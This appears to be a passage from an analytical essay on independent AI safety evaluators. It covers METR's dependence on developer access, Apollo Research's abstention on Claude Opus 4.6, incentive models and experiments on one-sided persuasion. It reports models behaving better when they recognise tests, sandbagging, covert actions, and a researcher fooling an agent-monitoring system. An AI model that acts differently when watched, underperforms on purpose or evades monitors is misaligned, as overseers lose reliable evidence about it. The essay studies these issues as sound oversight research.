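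However, any company could leave the exercise without METR telling anyone, up until the company approved the use of its information. A company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. Even if none did, the option to leave gave METR a reason to keep the private reports acceptable to the companies.

The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set "a relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety, which protected whichever company would have compared worst.

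METR admits that it sometimes dropped a criticism of a company when it considered the point "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Such an omission can protect the evaluator and also favour the company. Suppose an evaluator thinks it 70% likely that a company's monitoring has a certain weakness. Readers would benefit from knowing this, with the uncertainty stated. But if the claim is wrong, the company can produce records that refute it, and the evaluator looks careless and strains the relationship. Equally uncertain praise carries little of this risk. If the evaluator therefore demands stronger proof for criticism than for praise, its report may be too favourable overall even if every sentence is true. Opacity worsens this bias because an evaluator with less access can prove fewer of its criticisms.

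The omissions may also be innocent. Careful writers leave out weak and marginal claims of every kind, and METR did not consider these particularly relevant. To tell the two readings apart, we would need to know whether METR also dropped equally weak claims that were flattering. Its summary mentions omitting only unflattering ones.

METR replies that it stands by its claims and conclusions despite these considerations. It says the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the cases it noted. It also concedes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for disclosure.

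METR's conclusion about rogue deployments did not favour the companies, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. The same month, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic had given METR non-public material for that review, and later gave it employee-like access in October. So METR has criticised a company it depends on without losing access, although one case cannot show how often it softens criticism in advance.

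### The dispute over METR's independence

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company should embed outside evaluators such as METR, and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too close to Anthropic and too small, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. A government supervisor, by contrast, does not need a bank's permission to stay.

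Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors. The comparison is fair, but few people outside this social circle have experience testing frontier models, so equally strict rules might exclude many of the best-qualified evaluators.

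Formal rules may also miss the most important kind of dependence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, for not addressing how the prospect of future access influences present evaluations. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who has a job offer from the company he is judging and worries that he will lose both the job and the next invitation if his report is anything short of glowing. According to Bak-Coleman, the standard's employment check does not cover pending job offers. A rule could require evaluators to disclose such an offer, but the hope of another invitation remains in any system where the developer chooses who comes back.

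Readers usually know too little to judge these pressures. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully they described the circumstances of the evaluation. The seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes all scored zero for explaining how the company or institute had selected and paid the evaluators. METR's later candour is therefore unusual, and it is no reason to treat METR as more compromised than evaluators that disclose nothing.

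Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a demanding standard for evaluators, who should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition more easily than the operational one, because it relies on free model use and revocable access. Accenture, a consulting firm, has the more familiar conflict of interest, since Anthropic pays it for its evaluations. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding is one of the four changes that worked in Gujarat.

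Some of the criticism applies more to others' claims about METR than to METR's own. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* excerpts a statement METR made after early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude, saying that it had not audited either model and had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors implies a much more demanding role for METR.

The main argument for voluntary access is that it produces evidence nobody could otherwise get. METR says its broad and deep work inside the four companies let it put limits on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. Companies privately reported incidents in which their agents misbehaved. One METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. A tester with only API access could not have found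 this weakness, which reflected badly on Anthropic.

The threshold model gives a rough idea of when access is worth some leniency. Suppose again that 90% of systems are safe and that society considers a false clearance 3 times as bad as a false alarm. An independent evaluator that shares society's priorities but has poor evidence (d′ = 0.5) clears 97% of unsafe systems. An insider that has good evidence (d′ = 2) but considers a false alarm twice as bad as a false clearance clears 67% of unsafe systems. The lenient insider does less harm here, but this assumes that its leniency is moderate. If unfavourable verdicts harm the evaluator enough and its errors seldom come to light, it will clear everything, and its access will only make the clearances more convincing.

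Voluntary access can therefore help even when the evaluator is somewhat lenient, as its defenders say, but that does not justify the evaluator's dependence on the developer. An evaluator with the same good evidence but society's priorities would clear only 33% of unsafe systems. In this example, ending the dependence would prevent about as many false clearances as the access did.

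## What AI evaluators say when they cannot see enough

Besides clearing a model or warning against it, an AI evaluator with too little evidence for a verdict can decline to judge, answer a smaller question, compare the model with older ones, reject the developer's argument as unproven, or complain publicly about its access. Evaluators did all five in 2026. An honest evaluator with poor evidence might choose any of them, but so might one that mainly wanted to avoid blame.

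### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo Research early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026 to test for signs of misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that the developer did not intend. It released the model on 5 February with a safety report, the *System Card* (2026), which includes a summary that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed. Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, which researchers call verbalised evaluation awareness. Apollo judged that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take a long time to develop. It therefore "decided to not provide any formal assessment" and added that readers should not treat its tests as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic wrote that the work "did not yield conclusive results".

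Apollo had good reason to distrust its own clean result. When a model recognises a test, good behaviour is weak evidence that it is aligned, though bad behaviour is still informative. Suppose that one model in ten is misaligned, that an aligned model passes a test 99% of the time, and that a misaligned model that recognises the test passes 95% of the time. A pass lowers the chance of misalignment only from 10% to 9.6%, while a failure raises it to 36%. If misaligned models could not recognise the test and passed only 30% of the time, a pass would lower the chance to 3.3%.

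Apollo's other verdicts fit this pattern. Its *Scheming research* page lists contributions to 16 system cards between August 2024 and July 2026, and Opus 4.6 is the only case where it declined to assess the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also showed strong evaluation awareness, but Apollo had unfavourable evidence to report in that case, because it found signs of sandbagging. Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had ever observed, and Apollo highlights that rate rather than a judgment about risk. Apollo's findings on OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day as Opus 4.6, so it was not avoiding verdicts in general.

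Experimental evidence also suggests that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a joint project with OpenAI in which researchers edited o3's written reasoning. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

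In a related check on Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that represents evaluation awareness. It concluded that this awareness may have modestly reduced the model's concerning behaviour, and that a much less aware Opus 4.6 would have looked only slightly worse. The check requires access to the model's internals, and Apollo argues that developers should give outside evaluators equivalent tools. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from wider access, but the experiments support its argument because they gave the developer evidence on the question that made Apollo abstain, and black-box testing could not have supplied that evidence.

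### Smaller questions and relative answers

UK AISI did report results after testing an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days, on the narrower question of whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. It found no sabotage on its tasks, and found that the model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Opus 4.5. In a paragraph on limitations, UK AISI warned that a model might sabotage research only very rarely, or only when it was confident it would not be caught. It added that evaluation awareness complicated the results and that it had tested no other route to harm.

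UK AISI and Apollo may have seen different evidence. UK AISI found that the model mentioned evaluation in only 2.3% of interactions, whereas Apollo observed high levels of such mentions, perhaps because its scenarios looked more artificial. But a model that rarely mentions a test may still recognise one. When UK AISI asked Opus 4.6 which of two conversations was an evaluation, the model chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

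UK AISI also committed itself to more than Apollo did. Its finding would be in doubt if anyone ran the same tasks and caught the model sabotaging research, while no later incident could contradict Apollo's statement. UK AISI's narrower question gave readers some usable facts, though neither evaluator told them whether the model was safe.

In September 2026, METR narrowed its scope further for Claude Opus 5.5. It had ten business days of API access and used five tasks to investigate whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR (2026) wrote that its work was "not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies, and it did not try to assess the model's alignment. With a small team and ten days, METR may have been wise to answer two questions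 well rather than attempt more. But readers cannot learn from its summary whether Anthropic followed its own rules or whether the model is trustworthy.

Evaluators also narrow their claims because models become too capable for the tests to measure. In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test Claude Mythos 5 but could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was warning that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

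Evaluators can also claim less by comparing a model with its predecessors. In December 2025 Apollo judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm by scheming. Its headline findings on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 were only that it had found no evidence of substantially higher risk than in its baseline models. The change may reflect greater uncertainty, although Apollo had already used a comparison for GPT-4.5.

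Comparing a newer model with an older one partly cancels out a test's weaknesses, because they affect both models. The comparison fails if the newer model is better at recognising tests, as UK AISI found with Opus 4.6, because it will then look safer than it is. Small increases in risk can also accumulate. If each release carried 20% more risk than the last and every evaluator called that difference insubstantial, the risk after ten releases would be about six times as high.

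An evaluator can also judge the developer's argument rather than the model. METR's finding that Anthropic's case on automated research was inadequately supported was similar to a verdict of "not proven". METR did not have to show that the risk was high, so it ran little danger of raising a false alarm. But this kind of verdict can tell the developer what is missing, unlike a general statement that nobody can rule out harm.

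Finally, an evaluator can complain about its access before it reaches any conclusion. In November 2026, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work. Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a warning that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. Such a complaint gives an evaluator an excuse in advance, but it also endangers the relationship with the developer, so an evaluator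 that cared only about its own comfort would probably stay quiet and add a caveat at the end.

### When the developer is the cautious one

Developers also take precautions when their evidence is inconclusive. In August 2025 OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as having High capability in biology and chemistry, which in biology means that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe harm. OpenAI activated the corresponding safeguards even though, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. Anthropic made a similar choice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, before establishing that the model required them.

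A developer that takes a precaution has to pay for it. Safeguards take work to build, slow the product down and block some legitimate users. Suppose that they cost the developer S and would prevent an accident that would cost it H. A developer that considers only its own interests adopts them when

P(unsafe) × H > S

The choice therefore shows that the developer puts P(unsafe) above S/H, which is 2% if S is 1 and H is 50. An outside evaluator does not pay for the safeguards it recommends. If it would lose only 0.05 in goodwill by warning, and would also lose 50 by missing a danger, its warning shows only that it puts the probability above 0.1%. The same cautious statement is therefore weaker evidence of danger from an outside evaluator than from the developer, unless the evaluator also has something substantial to lose by warning.

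Apollo probably did not lose a fee by abstaining. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally charges market rates and accepts no work in which payment depends on the outcome. Apollo could still have lost future work. Of the four later system cards it lists up to July 2026, three are from OpenAI, one is from Meta and none is from Anthropic. The list does not show why, and Anthropic wrote at the time of the abstention that it remained interested in testing with Apollo.

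A developer's caution is also an imperfect signal, because treating a model as dangerous can make the company look responsible and its product look powerful. Precautions are also easier to repeat than to introduce. OpenAI had already treated the earlier ChatGPT agent as High capability, so it did not have to design safeguards from scratch for GPT-5. Anthropic's decision to apply its ASL-3 standard to Claude Opus 4 is more informative than its decision to apply the same standard to Opus 4.6 nine months later, when the safeguards already existed.

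Developers may also be less cautious when caution would be burdensome. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its next capability thresholds "is becoming increasingly difficult". One threshold was the ability to do everything a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic does. Opus 4.6 had exceeded most of the test scores meant to rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

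As a precaution, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments" to comply with its policy. The report took staff time, but this was a much smaller burden than holding the model back. It did not delay the release because Anthropic planned to publish it shortly after the launch.

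Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes a precaution with a more visible downside. Anthropic temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) while it worked to reduce its filters' false-positive rate. False positives annoy Anthropic's customers, so the company has a reason to reduce them that an outside evaluator lacks.

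### Telling honest uncertainty from defensiveness

The caveats from Apollo, METR and UK AISI may simply be accurate, although their wording alone is not enough to tell. In Apollo's case this is the more natural reading, because the obstacle was real, Apollo explained it, and a favourable assessment would presumably have pleased Anthropic more than no assessment.

If fear of blame makes evaluators cautious, they should become less cautious when nobody can blame them. Frakes and Gruber were able to test this on doctors because the law prevents some military patients from suing. Researchers could test it on AI evaluators by giving them all the same file of results and telling half that their verdicts would stay anonymous. If the named evaluators warned or abstained more often, blame would be the likely reason. Repeating the experiment with a file that contains less information would show whether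 blame matters more under opacity, as the threshold model predicts. The main weakness is that people may judge an imaginary release more casually than a real one.

Evaluators' warnings could also prove false more often than the evaluators said they would, but checking this would require them to state probabilities. About one in ten models given a 10% risk should turn out to be unsafe, whereas "we cannot rule out serious harm" is compatible with any outcome. Even with probabilities, there are few assessments to check. If Apollo had given a 10% risk in all 16 of its listed assessments, and those estimates were accurate, there would still be a 19% chance that every model turned out safe. It would take 29 safe models in a row to bring that chance below 5%. Harm may also be absent because the warning led people to prevent it, as with Y2K.

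Comparing an evaluator's estimates before and after it gets better access is a quicker way to check for excess caution than waiting for accidents. In September 2026, METR thought Claude Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. METR (2026) based this view on API access and some information from Anthropic, and later published an assessment that drew on much more internal information. Researchers could collect many such pairs of assessments. As an unbiased evaluator learns more, its estimates should rise about as much as they fall. If the later estimates were consistently more reassuring, the earlier ones were too cautious, although this would not show whether fear of blame was the cause.

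A third sign of defensiveness would be a gap between what evaluators believe privately and what they publish. METR has disclosed a good deal about how its texts change before publication:

- Anthropic could veto or redact the review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They report that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.
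- OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on confidential information. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's review changed no conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.
- METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and documented the differences. The two reviews covered different versions of Anthropic's report, so the differences need not reflect any pressure.

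These disclosures are reassuring about the developers' edits, but most of them rest on METR's account alone. They also cover only changes made after METR wrote its draft, and an evaluator that expects a company to read its draft may soften it beforehand. Most importantly, they could reveal bias from a developer's edits, which would usually make a verdict more lenient, but not bias from fear of public blame, which would make the published verdict more cautious than the evaluator's staff thought necessary. An anonymous survey of the staff on the day of publication could detect both kinds of bias.

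Neither METR, in its disclosures, nor Staufer and colleagues, in their survey of evaluation reports, measured whether fear of blame changed any verdict. The survey scored what evaluators revealed about their circumstances. The reasons to suspect AI evaluators of defensiveness come mainly from theory and from other professions.

### What developers and readers do with an abstention

Opus 4.6 went on sale ten days after Apollo received its second version of the model. In the process Anthropic describes, its own teams test a model, another internal team criticises their report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide which safeguards the model needs. Outside assessments contribute evidence, but the process does not require an outside evaluator's approval. Apollo's abstention therefore counted as neither a pass nor a failure, and there is no sign that it delayed the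 release. By contrast, an auditor's disclaimer can stop a listed American company from filing its accounts.

METR gave Anthropic another outside opinion on Opus 4.6 when it reviewed the sabotage report. But METR published its review in March, more than a month after the release, and a review of a written argument could not replace the behavioural tests that Apollo had thought necessary.

Readers can misread an abstention as reassurance or as a warning. Someone who remembers only that Apollo found no egregious misalignment will be more reassured than Apollo intended. Treating the abstention as a warning about the model also goes too far, because Apollo said its testing was not evidence against the model's alignment. The abstention is more informative about the state of testing than about Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi drew this distinction in *Claude Opus 4.6*, arguing that Anthropic was right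 to release the model but that its process was breaking down and might not reach the right answer for Opus 5.

Narrow verdicts can also seem to support broader claims once a developer cites them. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic reported that the model remained far from replacing its researchers and that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. It added that external testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination". That can be true even though METR did not set out to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds, since findings can be consistent with a claim without confirming it. But the determination appears under the heading of Anthropic's scaling policy, so a reader could easily assume that an outsider had checked compliance.

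Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), gives even less detail. One sentence names METR among the external evaluators that tested the model before release, but it does not mention the limits METR had set on its work. The sentence would still be true if every evaluator had abstained from giving a verdict.

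## Whether one-sided documentation informs or merely persuades

An evaluator that cannot see enough for itself can ask the developer for more information. Developers provide benchmark scores, internal test results and questionnaire answers, and some write a risk report, which argues that the risk from their models is acceptably low. This material could make verdicts much more accurate, because the developer knows far more about its models than the evaluator does. But the developer also wants a favourable verdict and decides what to include.

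### A test for documentation

Documentation makes an evaluator more accurate if it leads the evaluator to clear more safe systems without clearing more unsafe ones. If the evaluator clears more of both and gets no better at telling them apart, the documentation has only made the evaluator more permissive.

The threshold model shows how much these effects can differ. The earlier evaluator has weak evidence (d′ = 1) and a blame ratio of 20, and believes that 90% of systems are safe. Suppose one developer gives it raw data from tests it could not run, which raises d′ to 2. Another gives it general assurances that any developer could write, which leave d′ at 1 but raise the evaluator's confidence in the system's safety from 90% to 97% before it looks at its own evidence.

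| Documents | d′ | Safe systems cleared | Unsafe systems cleared | Unsafe share of cleared systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 38% | 10% | 2.7% |
| Informative | 2 | 73% | 8% | 1.2% |
| Merely reassuring | 1 | 84% | 49% | 6.1% |

Even a safe system is more likely to be cleared if its documentation is reassuring than if it is informative. A developer that is certain its model is safe therefore has as much reason to write reassuring documents as one that is hiding something.

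The reassured evaluator's mistake is to treat the documents as 3.6 times as likely to come from the developer of a safe system as from the developer of an unsafe one. That is the ratio needed to move from 90% to 97%, or from odds of 9 to 1 to about 32 to 1. If the ratio were correct, the extra confidence would be justified, and a developer that failed to produce such documents would deserve extra suspicion. But if any developer could write them, the ratio is 1 and the evaluator should stay at 90%.

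Real documents will often both inform and persuade, in which case the evaluator clears more unsafe systems while also getting better at telling them from safe ones. The clearance rates for safe and unsafe systems are enough to separate the two effects. Converting each rate into standard deviations on the normal curve and subtracting the unsafe value from the safe one gives d′. For the reassuring documents, d′ is 0.98 − (−0.02) = 1.0, the same as with no documents.

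A permissive shift can be good for society. Out of 1,000 systems, the reassured evaluator clears about 408 more safe ones and 40 more unsafe ones. That is an improvement if a false clearance does less than about ten times as much harm as a false alarm, because the evaluator was previously refusing too many safe systems. But in that case one error is only offsetting another, and each clearance is more than twice as likely to be wrong as before.

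The test requires systems whose safety is known for certain, and frontier AI has few of those. The evidence therefore has to come from economic theory, experiments on questions with known answers, and older industries where companies are asked to argue that their own products are safe.

### When silence gives the developer away

Economists have a well-known argument that one-sided disclosure can inform evaluators. Suppose that developers' systems carry risks of 1%, 2% and so on up to 10%, in equal numbers, and that each developer can either prove its own figure or stay silent. If all were silent, an evaluator would assume the average of 5.5%, so every developer with a lower risk would disclose its figure. The remaining developers would then average 8%, so those at 6% and 7% would disclose theirs too. This would continue until only the developers at 10% had nothing to gain from disclosure,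 and evaluators could infer their risk from their silence.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a general version of this result and credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. In the model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may withhold any of them but may not lie. The buyer assumes anything missing is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything that matters. Following a similar logic, the scorecard AI Lab Watch marked Google down for saying little about security. Such scepticism may also explain some of the low unsolicited ratings that agencies give to opaque banks.

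The result depends on the buyer's ability to detect that something is missing. Milgrom points out that the buyer must in effect be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." AI evaluators can rarely do this. Suppose that 10% of systems are unsafe, that half of developers have run a test that settles the question, and that an evaluator cannot tell which half. Developers with good results publish them. The silent developers are then those that never ran the test and those that got bad results, and only 18% of their systems are unsafe. If the evaluator knew that every developer had run the test, it could conclude that any silent developer's system was unsafe.

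Full disclosure also fails when the reader is short of time. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a limited number of facts, and the salesman presents the most favourable ones. The buyer knows this and discounts them, but some of the information is still lost. When the results are pass or fail, almost all of it can be lost. Suppose a safe system has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 tests and an unsafe one has a 60% chance. If the evaluator picks five tests at random, a safe system is 7.6 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass them all. If the developer picks the five, more than 99.9% of unsafe systems will have five passes to show. An evaluator with a few days to read a long safety report is in a similar position unless it chooses which pages to read.

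Disclosure may also have drawbacks for the developer, such as taking staff time or revealing a secret that a competitor could use. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that under some conditions such drawbacks lead each party to disclose less when others disclose more. The reader can end up worse off with an additional informant or better outside information. An evaluator that improves its own tests might therefore receive less information from the developer, although this possibility comes from a model and nobody has shown that it happens in AI.

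### Choosing what to measure and when to stop

A developer that reports every result truthfully can still influence the verdict by choosing which tests to run. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, and the prosecutor wants convictions. The prosecutor must by law report the full outcome of the investigation, but also chooses how to conduct it.

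A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 of the innocent ones. Incriminating results then occur in 60% of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% are innocent and how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

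This investigation does not make the judge more accurate. Without it, the judge would acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time. With it, the judge correctly convicts the guilty 30% and correctly acquits another 40%, for the same total of 70%.

An AI developer could do the same to the strict evaluator. If 10% of systems are unsafe, that evaluator refuses every system when it has no other evidence, because the risk is above its 4.8% cut-off. The developer's best test is one that every safe system and 45% of unsafe ones pass. A pass lowers the risk to just under the cut-off, so the evaluator clears 94.5% of systems. The documents are accurate and informative, since safe systems pass more often, but they contain only as much information as the developer needs to win approval. No developer could tune a test this finely, but developers do decide how many attempts a model gets at a dangerous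 task and what score counts as alarming, and each choice can make the test easier or harder to pass.

A developer can get much the same result from ordinary tests if it chooses when to stop. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a company that pays for research, publishes the results as they arrive, and asks for approval when it likes. The company stops as soon as the evidence is just good enough to convince the evaluator, before further results can weaken it. If research is free and instant, this produces no false alarms but too many false clearances. An evaluator that can commit to a standard of evidence in advance would avoid both errors.

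That ranking largely reverses once research takes time and money. An evaluator that does not pay for the research tends to demand too much of it, so the company abandons good products whose worth would be too expensive to prove. Giving the company more control can then be better for society. Even the evaluator benefits from promising a more lenient standard than it would otherwise apply, because the company will then keep testing for longer. This is a serious argument against responding to biased documents by demanding ever more of them. But Henry and Ottaviani count the company's gain from approval as part of society's benefit, and the case for company control weakens if the harm from a false clearance far exceeds that gain.

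All these models assume that readers draw the right conclusions from what they know about the author's motives, but real readers may not. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which researchers could choose their samples to win an evaluator's approval. The researchers behaved much as theory predicted, but the evaluators did not, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

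### Explanations that persuade whether right or wrong

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an adviser's reasons help people judge its advice. The 1,626 participants, recruited online, either decided whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. An AI recommended an answer and stated its confidence. For some participants, it also gave an explanation, either by highlighting the most influential words in a review or by giving a short written argument for an answer to a logic question. Participants earned bonuses for doing well, and they had good reason to look for the AI's mistakes because it was about as accurate as they were.

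People working alone judged the beer reviews correctly 82% of the time. Seeing the AI's recommendation and confidence raised this to 89%, and with an explanation added it was 88%. Explanations didn't significantly help on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanations caused a permissive shift, in which people agreed with the AI more often but were no better at deciding when they should.

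The book reviews were an exception, because there the same kind of explanation made people more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on that task were easy to spot, and that participants who noticed a few learned to rely on the AI less. If so, an explanation does the least damage when readers can check the answer themselves, which an evaluator facing an opaque system can't do.

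### One advocate or two

Experiments on AI debate come closer to the developer's position than a recommendation with reasons, which is fairly neutral advice, because they use advisers whose job is to win. Researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a less knowledgeable judge picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it.

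In Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges answered hard questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. Advisers had access to the stories and could quote passages, which a program checked against the text. A single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 60% of the time with no adviser, 78% with one, and 88% with two opposing advisers.

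One-sided advice was much better than none, even from an adviser that was wrong as often as right. Khan and colleagues warn that debate results like theirs depend on evidence the judge can verify, because otherwise the adviser on the wrong side could invent a different story. The most common reason human judges with a single adviser went wrong was that they failed to draw out the key passages from an adviser that had no incentive to supply them.

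Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive, for instance by having a model write several versions of an argument and submitting the most convincing one. With language models as judges, more persuasive debaters made the verdicts more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. If the same is true of companies, an evaluator that reads only the developer's side should expect its verdicts to become less accurate as developers get better at writing for evaluators.

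If most systems are safe, an adviser that is wrong half the time is a poor stand-in for a developer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the adviser chose the answer it thought correct and was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the task type. The judges, also language models, found it equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent arguing back, judges followed the adviser slightly less often when it was right but caught many more of its mistakes.

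On the reading tasks, however, judges who heard only the adviser were more accurate overall than judges who heard a debate. A judge who always agrees with an adviser that is right 88% of the time will also be right 88% of the time. Similarly, if 90% of systems are safe, an evaluator that clears every system will be 90% accurate overall but catch none of the unsafe ones. Every judge on the reading tasks, even the weakest model, did best when it read the article itself, a result that favours access over argument of any kind.

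Two later experiments again used human judges. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of them. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they heard a debate. It went from 61.4% to 60.0% after they questioned a single adviser, which was again right about half the time.

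The second figure changed little, but people's behaviour changed a lot. In the published breakdown of sessions, agreement with the single adviser rose after people heard from it, from 62% to 84% when it was right and from 39% to 63% when it was wrong. These rates convert to a d′ of about 0.6 before and 0.7 after, a difference that chance could easily produce. This is the clearest example of a permissive shift in these experiments, because people became much more likely to agree with the adviser but hardly any better at telling when it was right.

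In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that an AI model was right most of the time, which is closer to what an evaluator believes about an established developer. The questions covered law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, and the model's answer was correct for three out of four. After talking to it, participants were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. Reading arguments for both possible answers beforehand made no significant difference overall, but participants who did so moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. That last finding came from an unplanned analysis, and these participants' stated confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right.

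In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants checked the model's answers through online research and became more confident even in the wrong ones. This is discouraging for evaluators who hope to correct for a developer's account with some checking of their own.

Most practical uses of AI advice are still one-sided. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the same position as the judge in a consultancy. It cites earlier work in which many human errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

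Professional evaluators should be harder to persuade than these participants, who were mostly members of the public spending about ten minutes on a question. Evaluators have expertise, their own tests and good reason to distrust the author. But their questions are also harder. And while the experimenters could check the participants' answers, an evaluator persuaded to clear a system wrongly may never find out.

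### Safety cases and the loss of Nimrod XV230

Engineers have argued for years about one-sided documentation because several industries depend on it in the form of safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The company that builds or operates the system usually writes it, and a regulator or independent assessor reviews it. Railways and carmakers must produce safety cases, and makers of medical devices increasingly must too. A developer's risk report is much the same kind of document.

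The best-known failure involved RAF Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that an exposed hot pipe ignited. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005 at a cost of over £400,000, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

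Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in the Nimrod Review of 2009 that the safety case was "a lamentable job from start to finish" and had missed the key dangers. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the inquiry's explanation that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. In the threshold model's terms, they began with a very high P(safe), and writing the document did little to test it, even with an independent adviser involved.

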